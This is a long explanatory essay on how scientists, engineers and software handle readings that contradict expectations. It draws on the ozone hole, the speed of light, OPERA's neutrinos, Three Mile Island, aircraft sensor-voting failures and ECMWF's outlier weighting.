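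Slow processing looks like the largest cause, but faster computers alone might not have helped much. The South Pole station's readings were wrong from October to December 1983, so they would have contradicted the satellite just as much if the team had checked that winter. The team would still have needed another source, which Shanklin's letter could have provided if it had reached the right people while they were looking at the October data.

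NASA's scientists are defending their own work in these accounts, but the conference summary supports them, because they submitted it five months before the British paper came out. Joe Farman was more critical. In an interview that another reader quotes beneath Schmidt's article, he says that the software was flagging about 70% of the October data and "no-one was looking at it". That was true until the following summer, when the team first processed the data. Farman also thought that NASA knew of the low values by about January 1985, which is consistent with a summary written in December.

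Schmidt blames poor communication between separate groups more than excessive trust in algorithms. He also thinks that if Farman's group hadn't found the hole, one of the others soon would have, with a similar effect on the negotiations that led to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting gases.

I would add one thing to Schmidt's account, which is that the two instruments did not get equal scrutiny.

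The team looked hard for a fault in the satellite's readings because they were surprising, but an error of more than 100 DU remained in the South Pole readings because they were what everyone expected.

### Seeing what you expect

Expectations can affect an observation before anyone has consciously judged it. For *On the Perception of Incongruity* (1949), Bruner and Postman showed 28 students five playing cards each, using a device that displays images briefly. Between one and four of the five were cards printed in the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to a full second, until the student named it correctly twice in a row.

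Students needed an average of 28 milliseconds to recognise a normal card and 114 to recognise an altered one. They had identified every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but after a second they still hadn't identified about one altered card in ten. All but one of the students mistook an altered card for a normal one at least once. A student shown a red six of spades might confidently report the six of spades or the six of hearts. Half of the students saw some of the red spades and clubs as an in-between colour, such as purple or brown. One student, after a fairly long look at a card, was no longer sure it was a playing card.

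Students needed 360 milliseconds to recognise their first altered card, 230 after they had seen one, and 84 after they had seen two or three. Practice with normal cards didn't help, so the improvement probably came from learning that altered cards existed, although the design couldn't fully separate this from general practice.

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn later used the experiment to illustrate how scientists resist anomalies, but slow recognition isn't necessarily resistance. A 28-millisecond glimpse is weak evidence, and red spades are extremely rare, so "six of spades" was a sensible guess. Once a student had seen a few altered cards, such cards were no longer rare, and the student needed less evidence to recognize them. This explanation works less well for the cards that students still got wrong after a full second. FORRT's replication database entry, *On the Perception of Incongruity*,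 lists one repeat of the experiment, by Horner and Tung in 2011. Horner and Tung thought their mixed results were inconsistent with resistance.

### Eight responses to an anomaly

Scientists usually have much longer than a second to look at their data. The psychologists Chinn and Brewer (1993), in *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, listed seven ways in which scientists and science students respond to results that contradict their theories. When they tested the list, in *An Empirical Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (1998), it held up fairly well, but they had to add an eighth response, which is third here:

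1. Ignore the data.
2. Reject the data as the product of bad methods, chance or fraud.
3. Say that it is unclear whether the data are valid.
4. Decide that the theory was never meant to cover such data.
5. Accept that the theory can't explain the data yet, but expect that it will.
6. Reinterpret the data so that they fit the theory.
7. Accept the data and make a minor change to the theory.
8. Accept the data and change the theory.

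NASA's ozone team gave the third response throughout the summer of 1984. This response is the human equivalent of flagging data, and it was reasonable while a trusted station contradicted the satellite. The people who told Chubachi to check the calibration may have been responding the same way, or they may have been politely rejecting the data. If the calibration turned out to be fine, their next step would have shown which.

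The list doesn't show how often scientists choose each response, or how often they are right to. Rejecting an anomaly is correct if the apparatus was faulty. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn describe the evidence from historical studies as mixed. Kulkarni and Simon found that some famous scientists made important discoveries by deliberately pursuing surprising results. Tweney argued that Michael Faraday did well by first looking for support for a new idea and trying to disprove it only later, which would mean setting some early anomalies aside.

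Famous discoveries are a poor sample of how scientists treat observations that do not fit, because historians seldom write about anomalies that turned out to be errors, such as those caused by a dirty test tube. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar instead studied scientists' reasoning while they were doing their research, an approach he called "in vivo". An observer in the laboratory can record how people react to a strange result before anyone knows whether it is real.

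### The speed of light

Physicists publish uncertainty estimates with their measurements, so others can later check how well they judged their own errors. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff did this for a range of quantities. A 98% confidence interval should miss the true value about 2% of the time. Among 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% of the intervals missed the value they were tested against. In seven other sets of measurements, the figure ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

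Measurements from the same period sometimes share the same error, which overconfidence doesn't explain. In *Escape from Zanzibar*, the philosopher Isaac (2022) describes how this happened with measurements of the speed of light, now known to be about 299,792 km per second.

| Year | Measured by | Result (km per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 ± 6 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 ± 15 |
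| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 ± 10 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 ± 14 |
| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 ± 9 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 |

In 1942 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence and recommended a value of 299,776 km/s for the speed of light, give or take 4. Later values differed from this by about four standard deviations. In 1957 Birge noted that eight results from six investigators, using four methods, had agreed about twice as well as their stated errors predicted. Agreement this close should have raised suspicion, as it should when witnesses at a police line-up are unanimous.

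Birge's explanation was that a precise experiment always has many faults at first, and that the investigator looks for them only until the result is close to the accepted value.

A made-up example shows how this can preserve an error without any dishonesty. Suppose an apparatus has one fault that adds 20 km per second and another that subtracts 16. It first gives 299,796, well above the accepted 299,776. The investigator looks for the reason, then finds and corrects the fault that adds 20. The result is now exactly 299,776, so the investigator stops looking, with the other fault still in place. If the accepted value had been the correct one, 299,792, the same result would have looked 16 too low, and the investigator would have kept looking.

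Birge's own treatment of outliers also contributed. The 1935 experiment had produced nearly 3,000 readings, most close together but some widely scattered. Birge separated them into "good" and "bad" readings and based the uncertainty of 6 on the good ones. The full set gives an uncertainty of about 13, which would have put the modern value less than two standard deviations away. Down-weighting the scattered readings hid how large the error in the average might be, though it didn't cause that error.

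The correction came partly from people who used the speed of light in practical work. During the Second World War, British engineers guided bombers by timing radar signals, and found that the official speed of light gave wrong distances. Carl Aslakson found the same problem with an American system when he compared its distances with ground surveys. He checked the equipment and the calculations, and only as a last resort considered that the official speed might be wrong. Mary Jane Camplair of the Army Map Service had separately analysed the same kind of discrepancy, and her correction implied almost exactly the same speed as his.

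In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and found that physics results published close together in time are more likely to agree. Either expectations influence the results, or experiments from the same period share methods and therefore mistakes. Medical results did not show this pattern.

Bailey also looked at comparisons in which many laboratories measure the same sample without knowing the expected answer or each other's results. About 12% of pairs disagreed by more than five times their combined uncertainty, compared with 2.4% in particle physics. The laboratories and methods are too different for this to be a clean test of the effect of expectations, but it gives an idea of what unscreened results look like. One laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 units when the true figure was about 31, an error that any sensible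 plausibility check would have caught.

### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

In September 2011 the underground OPERA experiment at Gran Sasso in Italy reported that neutrinos, tiny particles that pass easily through rock, seemed to travel faster than light. Almost no physicist believed it. OPERA had timed a beam of neutrinos from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, about 730 km away. They seemed to arrive some 60 billionths of a second earlier than light would have.

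The difference was about six times the estimated uncertainty. In Bailey's figures, pairs of particle physics measurements differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty in 2.4% of cases, and by more than ten times in 0.4%. A gap of six or more therefore happens by mistake between once in 40 and once in 250 comparisons, far more often than the once in about 500 million experiments expected if errors followed a bell curve and the uncertainty estimate was right. Such a gap could make a claim at most about 250 times more likely, which is not nearly enough for a claim that began with a probability of less than one in a million.

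There was also direct evidence against the claim. In 1987 astronomers detected neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away, within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA had measured, they would have arrived about four years early. Those neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's, so they didn't disprove the claim, but any new theory would have had to explain the difference in speed.

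The OPERA team spent months looking for a mistake before presenting the result publicly. It offered no theory to explain the result and asked other physicists to examine it. The team also repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos, to rule out one possible source of error, and got nearly the same answer from 20 neutrinos. But this test used the same clocks. In early 2012 the team found a badly connected optical fibre that had delayed a timing signal by roughly enough to explain the result, along with a smaller fault in a clock. ICARUS, a separate experiment in the same underground laboratory, found that neutrinos from the same beam travelled at about the speed of light. By the time OPERA's results appeared in a journal, they no longer included the claim that neutrinos had travelled faster than light.

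Physicists were right to disbelieve the report, and they lost nothing by examining it. Their disbelief helped them decide where to look, since a timing fault was far more likely than a failure of relativity. Hume, by contrast, advised rejecting some reports "without farther examination". But publishing the anomaly hurt the team. Two of its leaders resigned in March 2012 after a divided vote of confidence, which may make other scientists more reluctant to announce a result they can't explain.

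### Blind analysis

Blind analysis is a way to prevent investigators from ending their search for errors when they reach the answer they expect. Someone adds a secret number to the data or alters the data in another reversible way. The investigators then correct every fault they can find, without knowing how close their result is to the accepted value. They undo the change only after they agree that the analysis is finished.

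In the speed of light example, suppose the secret number is 37. The apparatus first gives 299,833, and correcting the fault that adds 20 brings this down to 299,813. The investigator cannot tell that this corresponds to the accepted value, and so has no reason to stop looking for faults. The investigator might still miss the fault that subtracts 16, but not because the search ended when the result matched the expected answer.

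Isaac describes an elaborate version at Fermilab, where physicists measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. An outsider changed the rate of the experiment's clock by a small secret amount. Six groups then analysed the data separately, each with its own additional secret change, which it removed only after finalising its results. The groups learned the true clock rate only after they had compared results and decided to publish. The answer, announced in 2021, differed from the theoretical prediction by 4.2 standard deviations.

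Blinding keeps analysts' wishes from influencing a measurement, but it does not remove faults they have not found. OPERA's analysis was blind too. The team used outdated timing corrections until the end, so nobody could see whether the neutrinos were early, but the loose fibre still affected the answer. Blinding also does not check the value the result is compared with. In 2025 theorists revised the prediction for the muon, using a different method for its most difficult part, and most of the gap with Fermilab's measurement disappeared.

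When a blind analysis ends, the investigators may find that their answer looks absurd. If they search for faults again, they are back in the situation that Birge described, but if they don't, they could publish an obvious mistake. A reasonable compromise is to decide in advance which checks would justify reopening the analysis, and to report both the original answer and any later correction.

The method works best when investigators know beforehand what quantity they want to measure, and can hide it without hiding the signs of a broken instrument. Nobody on NASA's ozone team had planned to look for a hole over Antarctica, and the team found it because someone could see that the number of flags was unusual. Secretly shifting the ozone values might have made that harder to notice, and it wouldn't have corrected the readings from the South Pole.

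## What happens when a machine discards a true reading in an emergency?

NASA's ozone team had months to find out why its satellite and the South Pole station disagreed, but pilots and reactor operators may have only minutes, and they usually can't see for themselves whether an instrument is right. Software often decides which readings they see and which ones the controls respond to, so rejecting a true reading can change what they and the controls do.

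### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, several water pumps stopped at the Unit 2 reactor on Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down within seconds, but its fuel was still producing heat and needed cooling water. A relief valve had opened to let off pressure and then failed to close. Water escaped through it for more than two hours, until an operator closed a backup valve at about 6:19.

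The control panel had shown the relief valve as closed. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Investigation into Information Flow During the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the indicator responded to the electrical signal that controlled the valve, not to the valve's actual position. The operators had also learned in training that a leak would lower the pressure and the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor. This time the level rose off the scale, so they worried that the system was too full and cut back the emergency water supply. The water in the reactor eventually fell below the top of the fuel.

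Thermocouples, a kind of electrical thermometer, measured the temperature where water left the core. The plant's computer could report readings of up to 700°F (371°C). Above that it printed question marks, and it printed the same question marks if a thermocouple had broken. Anyone who saw them couldn't tell whether there was no information or very alarming information. A separate code for "too hot to display" would have removed the ambiguity at almost no cost. (An AI system that blocks a claim without recording the reason creates a similar problem.)

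At 4:10 that afternoon, a supervisor told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the computer was printing question marks because of a fault in either the sensors or the computer. The supervisor did not mention that extreme heat would also produce question marks. The NRC had first asked about the thermocouples almost four hours earlier and had heard nothing about them until then.

Gary Miller, the station manager, had asked for a check, and between 8 and 9 a.m. technicians bypassed the computer and took readings directly from the thermocouples. The readings ranged from 80°F to 2,620°F (27°C to 1,438°C). The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island explains that at roughly 2,200°F the metal tubes around the fuel can start to react with water. The reaction damages the fuel rods and produces hydrogen.

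Ivan Porter, who was working with the technicians, took the first few readings to Miller. Porter said some were above 2,000°F, some were low, and some thermocouples gave no reading. He thought the thermocouples might have melted and formed new electrical junctions, which would make the numbers unreliable. George Kunder, another senior staff member, was unfamiliar with these thermocouples and accepted Porter's opinion. Leland Rogers, who worked for the reactor's manufacturer, wasn't certain the readings were valid. Some of the technicians thought the core might be uncovered, but Porter didn't pass this on. The technicians took a complete set of readings after Porter left, but neither Miller nor the other senior staff knew of it that day.

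The staff had no training, experience or procedures for using these thermocouples, and the wide spread of the readings made them all look unreliable. Some probably were wrong, because part of the core is unlikely to have been at 80°F when the coolest water in the main pipes was above 300°F.

But a week later, a memo from Babcock & Wilcox (1979), the manufacturer, collected what specialists knew about thermocouples after extreme heat. One that had broken or formed a new junction would show nothing, or a very low and erratic temperature. One that still worked might have drifted, but usually downwards, so the true temperature was probably higher than the reading. The memo concluded that the cluster of high readings should not be disregarded. The evidence was thin. It came from conversations and from tests on narrower thermocouples, one of which had drifted upwards. Still, it described the likely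 errors, which the control room had no account of. Known faults could easily explain a reading of 80°F, but not one of 2,620°F. Porter's own explanation also required a core hot enough to melt the thermocouples.

Miller already believed the core was hot. Water and steam leaving the reactor were at 700 to 800°F, well above the 620°F limit of the control room display. When technicians first measured 729°F there, people doubted the figure because it was so high and outside the instrument's calibrated range, but they came to accept it. Even so, the NRC's investigators concluded that Miller did not realise the core had been uncovered and that he saw no further use for the thermocouples. They doubted that people with this training could have been expected to work out how badly the core was damaged. But they thought the full set of thermocouple readings, compared with the other temperatures, might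 have shown that the fuel was hot enough to react with steam.

The staff might have acted differently if they had believed the readings, although it was too late to prevent the leak, which had ended about two hours earlier. They resumed emergency water injection at less than the maximum rate, and they did not tell the state government that they were unsure whether the core was getting enough cooling.

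It might also have helped them to understand what happened at 1:50 p.m., when hydrogen burned inside the containment building and the pressure there jumped from about 3 to 28 pounds per square inch. Several people saw the jump on a recorder, and some heard a thud. Most blamed an electrical fault or a broken instrument. But water sprays had also come on, and these start only if at least two of the three pressure switches in a group respond. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission thought licensed operators should have recognised a real rise in pressure, and two shift supervisors later testified that they had. Miller did not learn of the jump until early on 30 March.

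The staff had a good reason not to suspect hydrogen, because according to the plant's safety analysis, it would take about four months after a leak to reach a flammable concentration. That estimate presumably assumed far less fuel damage than the thermocouple readings had already indicated. Because the staff had dismissed those true readings, the next one seemed less plausible to them than it should have.

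### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the result of the official French investigation, found that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The aircraft had three sets of speed measurements, and its flight control computers checked them as follows:

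1. The computers normally used the median, which is the middle one of the three speeds.
2. If one speed differed too much from the other two, they rejected it and used the average of those two.
3. If the remaining two then differed too much from each other, they rejected both and switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections, including none against a stall.
4. They also switched to this mode if the speed in use fell by more than 30 knots in one second.

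The computers correctly rejected the speeds, which were false. But the pilots received no message about the rejection and learned only of its consequences, such as the autopilot switching off. The pilot at the controls then raised the nose too far. The aircraft climbed steeply, lost speed and stalled.

An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, is too steep. Small vanes on the outside of the aircraft measure this angle by lining up with the airflow. In the reduced mode, a recorded voice calls out "stall" if the highest valid reading exceeds a threshold. The pilot should respond by lowering the nose.

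The vanes need moving air to line up with, so they can give meaningless readings when an aircraft is barely moving. To prevent false alarms, the designers made the computers treat all the angles as invalid and stop the stall warning if all three measured speeds were below 60 knots (111 km/h).

On Air France 447 the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. As the stall deepened, the angle of attack rose to about 40° and the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, so the system treated the angle readings as invalid and the warning stopped. It came back whenever at least one reading became valid again, which could happen when the pilot lowered the nose, the correct response. At least twice, the pilot seems to have reacted to the returning warning by raising the nose, after which the measured speed dropped and the warning stopped. Every valid angle reading from then until the crash was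 at least 35°, so none of these warnings was false.

The rule used doubtful speed readings to decide whether the angle-of-attack readings were valid. An A330 can't fly normally at less than 60 knots. Speed readings that low were either wrong, and so no reason to reject the angles, or right, in which case the aircraft was far too slow to stay in the air and the pilots needed a stall warning. Plenty of air was also moving past the vanes. The last recorded rate of descent was 10,912 feet per minute, or about 108 knots straight down. The speed probes point forwards, so they measure air from below poorly.

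The investigators did not treat this rule as a main cause of the accident. Their summary of events begins with the inconsistent speeds and then covers what the crew did or failed to do. Neither pilot mentioned the stall warning during the 54 seconds when it worked. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The BEA thought the warning's repeated stops and starts made it harder for him to understand the situation, but that by then it was doubtless too late to recover.

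The rule may have done more harm earlier. A few seconds after the computers changed mode, the stall warning sounded only briefly when it should have lasted several seconds, because some of the measured speeds had already dropped below 60 knots. The investigators list such short warnings, which could seem false, among the possible reasons the crew ignored the long one. They also mention poor training for stalls at high altitude, the lack of a visual warning, and shaking that the pilots could have mistaken for a sign of flying too fast.

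Another possible reason was the flight director, a pair of green bars on the pilots' screens that show how to steer. The bars vanished when the speed readings disagreed and came back once at least two sets of measurements had been valid for about a second. Their return suggested that they could be trusted, but following them during the stall would have meant keeping the nose up.

The BEA recommended that the European regulator review how the stall warning works when measured speeds are very low. It also asked the regulator to consider a specific message for cases like this one, where the computers had detected the problem but the pilots saw only its effects. It wanted the flight director to disappear or show suitable instructions during a stall warning.

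### Majority voting and XL Airways 888T

Aircraft often carry three sensors for the same quantity so that software can use majority voting, accepting a value that two sensors agree on and ignoring the third. This works well if one sensor breaks, but if two go wrong in the same way, the software will reject the only correct reading.

Something like this happened on 27 November 2008 to an Airbus A320 leased by XL Airways Germany. The airline was about to return the aircraft to its owner, and the crew was carrying out checks over the French coast near Perpignan. Three days earlier, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, workers had rinsed the aircraft with high-pressure water, probably without properly covering its angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into at least two of the three sensors and froze during level flight at about 32,000 feet, which fixed one vane at 4.2° and another at 3.7°,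 both normal angles for cruising. The BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* says that both vanes stayed there until the end of the flight.

One of the planned checks was to slow the aircraft until its automatic stall protection activated. The protection should have stopped the angle of attack from reaching a dangerous value. The captain slowed down and pulled the stick all the way back, but the protection did not activate, because two of the sensors still indicated a normal cruise.

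The third sensor was working, and although it had been outvoted on the protection, it could still trigger the stall warning, which it did at 99 knots. The captain applied full thrust and tried to lower the nose. But the automatic trim had already moved the horizontal tail surface fully towards nose-up, which the protection would have prevented, and the captain did not reset it by hand. The aircraft crashed into the sea 62 seconds after the first warning, and all seven people on board died.

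The frozen sensors were one of several causes. The crew began the check at about 4,000 feet, although the procedure called for at least 10,000. The pilots had no training in this kind of flight. They relied on the protection to end the manoeuvre that was meant to test it, and had not agreed on how to stop if it failed.

In 2014, the stall protection on an Airbus A321 pushed the nose down when nothing was wrong, because of a fault similar to one that had kept the protection off during a real stall in 2008. According to the Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 171411*, two sensors wrongly reported an angle of 4.5°. The limit is lower at high speed and was 4.2° at that moment, so the protection activated. The third sensor was correct, but the computer rejected its reading because it was programmed to accept two similar values.

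Engineers call a single fault that disables several supposedly independent parts a common-cause failure. In an invented example, each of three sensors fails on one flight in 10,000. If the failures are independent, two or more sensors will fail together on about one flight in 33 million. If careless washing also blocks two sensors on one flight in 100,000, joint failures become more than 300 times as frequent. Making each sensor ten times more reliable would then hardly help, because almost all the risk of joint failure comes from the washing.

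A common cause also makes the wrong readings more likely to match. Two sensors that broke at different times for different reasons would probably show different angles, and the software might detect the mismatch. The XL Airways sensors both froze in level flight, so they stuck at nearly the same angle.

The speed probes on Air France 447 also had a common-cause failure, since ice blocked them all within about a minute. The computers detected it partly because they checked for a sudden fall in speed, which doesn't depend on whether the probes agree. A frozen vane causes no sudden change, but its reading is distinctive because it stays the same when the aircraft slows down or turns. In 2016 the US regulator, the FAA, ordered airlines to install new computers on A320-family aircraft to better detect blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

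Designers can also combine the readings differently. The table shows what three simple rules would give if two sensors froze as they did on the XL Airways flight, and what they would give if a single sensor broke and showed 40°.

| Rule | Two sensors frozen at 4.2° and 3.7°, true angle 15° | One sensor broken at 40°, true angle 4° |
|---|---|---|
| Use the middle value | 4.2° | 4° |
| Use the average | 7.6° | 16° |
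| Use the highest value | 15° | 40° |

The middle value is right when one sensor breaks, but if two freeze at a low angle, the software needs the highest value instead. The best choice depends partly on how the software uses the value. A false stall warning distracts pilots, and too many lead them to ignore real ones. Automatic protection that activates wrongly can push an aircraft towards the ground, so it makes sense for a warning to respond to any one sensor, as the A330's does, but for automatic control to require more evidence.

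### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS took control on much weaker evidence. It automatically pushed the nose down if the angle of attack seemed too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, after false readings repeatedly activated MCAS. The crashes killed 346 people.

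On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor failed just after take-off and began to send false data. Fear of Landing's *The BEA Weighs In* reports that French investigators thought an object, most likely a bird, had broken the vane. The fault set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The right sensor was still working, so simply comparing the two sensors' readings would have shown that something was wrong.

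Boeing's earlier 737-800 already made this comparison. According to Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)*, a message appears if the two sensors differ by more than 10° for at least ten seconds. The delay keeps brief differences from causing false alarms.

MCAS accepted a false reading, whereas the systems on the Airbus flights had disregarded true ones. The Airbus accidents are therefore a poor argument for removing plausibility checks from aircraft. Without a check on speed, Air France 447's autopilot would have kept responding to false measurements.

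When two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. MCAS doesn't need to identify the faulty sensor, because it can leave the controls alone and alert the pilots. Boeing later changed it to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagree. The drawback is that MCAS will also stay off during a real approach to a stall if one sensor has failed.

The comparison would still miss two sensors that had frozen at the same angle, as on the XL Airways flight. Software can look for this by estimating the angle of attack from other measurements, such as the aircraft's pitch, speed and rate of climb. But an estimate that depends on airspeed will be wrong if the speed probes ice up, as they did on Air France 447.

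## Can outliers be used without letting errors in?

Aircraft software usually must either use a sensor's reading or ignore it. A weather forecasting system can also give a doubtful reading a small influence and check whether other readings support it. Forecasters know a good deal about the benefits and drawbacks of this approach because they can rerun the forecast of a past storm under different rules and compare the results with what the instruments recorded.

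### Comparing observations with a forecast

A computer forecast must start from an estimate of the whole atmosphere at a particular time, which meteorologists call an analysis. Instruments observe only parts of the atmosphere, so forecasting centres begin with a short forecast from the previous analysis, typically 6 to 12 hours ahead, and correct it towards the new observations.

The difference between an observation and this short forecast is its departure. If the forecast pressure at a station is 990 hectopascals (hPa) and the barometer reads 987, the departure is −3 hPa. With a single observation, the correction is a fixed share of the departure:

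correction = departure × F² ÷ (F² + O²)

Here F and O are the typical errors of the forecast and the observation. If both are 0.5 hPa, the correction is half the departure. This share doesn't depend on what the instrument reads (Holm, 2014, *Variational Quality Control*), so a faulty barometer that is 20 hPa off would shift the analysis by 10 hPa. The formula assumes that errors follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, in which an error that large would practically never happen.

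The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) used to reject readings that were too far from the forecast. *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control* (Tavolato and Isaksen, 2014) gives the typical limit for surface pressure as about 4 hPa. If the forecast and the reading each have errors of 0.5 hPa, the differences between them have a standard deviation of about 0.7 hPa, so 4 hPa is roughly six standard deviations. The limit varied with the type of station and the expected errors. *Huber norm quality control in the IFS* (Tavolato and Isaksen, 2010) gives a limit of about 6 hPa, and for land stations in late 2008 it was nearer 2.6 hPa.

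This rule is sensible on most days, but a forecast can easily be wrong by more than 4 hPa near the centre of a violent storm. The rule then rejects the readings that could have corrected the forecast. The next forecast starts from the uncorrected analysis, so it may be wrong in the same place and lead the software to reject the next readings too. In *An adaptive buddy check for observational quality control*, Dee, Rukhovets and colleagues (2000) explain more generally that a check based on average conditions tends to enforce them, because it rejects data whenever the weather is more variable than usual.

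### Two models of an outlier

How much influence an outlier should have depends on the error model, as it did for witnesses and lottery results. Until 2009, ECMWF used the "Gaussian plus flat" model, which assumes that most errors follow a bell curve but a small share are gross errors, equally likely to take any value in a wide range. Gross errors contain no information about the weather, so the model weights each reading by the probability that it is not a gross error.

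Suppose 1% of readings are gross errors, spread evenly over 10 standard deviations on either side of the forecast. A reading 3 standard deviations from the forecast is still probably good and keeps a weight of 0.90. The weight falls to 0.21 at 4 standard deviations and to practically zero at 6.

The alternative is the Huber distribution, named after the statistician Peter Huber. It is a bell curve in the middle, but beyond a transition point its tails are exponential, so they fall away much more slowly. The software chooses the analysis that minimises a total cost, to which each reading contributes more the further it is from the analysis. If x is a reading's departure in standard deviations and c is the transition point, the Huber cost is

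- x², if x is between −c and c
- 2c|x| − c², if x is further out

An ordinary bell curve has a cost of x² everywhere. Tavolato and Isaksen define a reading's weight as its Huber cost divided by its bell-curve cost. With a transition point of 1, a departure of 6 standard deviations has a weight of

(2 × 1 × 6 − 1²) ÷ 6² = 11/36, or about 0.31

| Departure (standard deviations) | Weight, Gaussian plus flat | Weight, Huber |
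|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

The Huber model gives less weight to slightly odd readings and more to very odd ones, so it isn't simply more lenient.

It is safe to keep very odd readings because each one has only a limited pull on the analysis. The pull is the weight multiplied by the departure. At full weight, a reading 6 standard deviations away pulls three times as hard as one 2 away, and a reading 60 away pulls thirty times as hard. With the Huber weights, the pull is about 1.8 at 6 standard deviations and 1.9 at 15, and it never reaches 2. (A strict Huber calculation would use the slope of the cost curve, which limits the pull to 1. ECMWF's definition of weight is somewhat more generous to outliers.)

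One broken barometer can do only limited damage, but several outliers that agree can move the analysis together. As the analysis gets closer to them, their departures shrink and their weights rise. Under the old model, a reading 6 standard deviations away started with almost no influence. Most such readings never reached the analysis, because ECMWF first compared readings with the forecast and permanently removed any that were beyond the limit.

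### Most outliers were not gross errors

To choose between the models, Tavolato and Isaksen collected departures over 18 months in 2006 and 2007, separately for each kind of instrument. In almost every case, the number of readings kept falling roughly exponentially at large departures, and the Huber distribution fitted well. The number would have levelled off if gross errors were common and could take any value. For nearly 29 million pressure readings from land stations in the northern hemisphere, the best transition point was 1.0, the value in the example above.

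One exception came from Chinese aircraft, which for about three months in 2007 reported temperatures above 0°C with a minus sign, so an actual temperature of 15°C became −15°C. This produced an almost flat tail on the cold side.

Tavolato and Isaksen suggest that gross errors have become rare because most stations are now automatic. People occasionally swap digits or write east for west in a report, but an automatic station tends to be either consistently right or consistently wrong. ECMWF can identify the consistently wrong stations from their records and blocklist them. The Huber distribution fits well only after those stations are excluded.

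Some true readings also belong on the blocklist. Many stations in Alpine valleys reported pressures 5 to 10 standard deviations above the forecast. Their barometers were accurate, but the model's terrain was too smooth to include narrow valleys, so it placed the ground above the stations, at a height where pressure is lower. Using these readings would have made the analysis worse.

Tavolato and Isaksen acknowledge that the 18-month study can't separate the observation error from the forecast error in each departure. Many of the large departures may have come from accurate instruments and bad forecasts. If so, the Huber distribution doesn't really describe instrument errors, but there is even more reason to keep the readings. The better test is whether using them improves the analysis.

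### Relaxing the limits

ECMWF adopted the Huber model in September 2009 for most measurements of wind, temperature and surface pressure from conventional instruments such as weather stations, balloons and aircraft. It left out humidity, which needed a different treatment, and satellite data, which clouds and rain can contaminate. It also relaxed the limits for outright rejection from about 5 standard deviations to about 15. The new limits were meant to catch obvious errors, such as a temperature of absolute zero.

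Tavolato and Isaksen compared the old and new rules on the same 5.4 million land pressure reports from late 2008.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected before the analysis | 0.58% | 0.19% |
| Used, but at less than a quarter of full weight | 0.11% | 0.42% |
| Total | 0.69% | 0.61% |

The new rules rejected about 21,000 fewer reports but gave a low weight to about 17,000 more. The combined total hardly changed, so they mainly down-weighted reports that the old rules would have rejected. For winds measured by ships, the share rejected fell from 0.77% to 0.02%, while the share given a low weight rose from 0.43% to 5.44%. The new rules therefore reduced the influence of many ship reports that the old ones had trusted.

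Over three months of test forecasts, the change improved results slightly in the northern hemisphere and made no difference in the southern, as one would expect if it matters only on a few days. One of those days came in June 2008, when several centres' five-day forecasts for Europe were exceptionally poor. ECMWF traced its poor forecast to balloon and aircraft readings taken about 12 km above North America. Its software had rejected most of them for being just outside the limits. When Tavolato and Isaksen reran the forecast with those readings included, it improved greatly.

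### Two storms in December 1999

Two severe storms, Lothar and Martin, crossed Europe on 26 and 27 December 1999. Dee and colleagues report that many forecasting models had predicted the storms several days ahead but then lost track of them in later, shorter forecasts. The main problem seems to have been how forecasting centres used new observations. When Martin reached the coast, the French weather service's forecast was so far off that a simple check rejected many of the most important pressure readings.

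France and Germany had plenty of good barometers, so these storms are useful for testing the rules. Tavolato and Isaksen reran both storms and compared the results with ERA-Interim, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which used the old rules.

ERA-Interim had rejected most of the pressure readings near the centre of the storm Martin. Meteorologists who checked the map by hand found that all the French readings were correct. The lowest was 963.5 hPa, while ERA-Interim's value at that station was 977 hPa, according to Holm's lecture. With the Huber rules, the centre of the storm moved west to where the barometer readings showed it. The lowest pressure anywhere in the analysis fell from 970 to 968 hPa, still 4.5 hPa too high.

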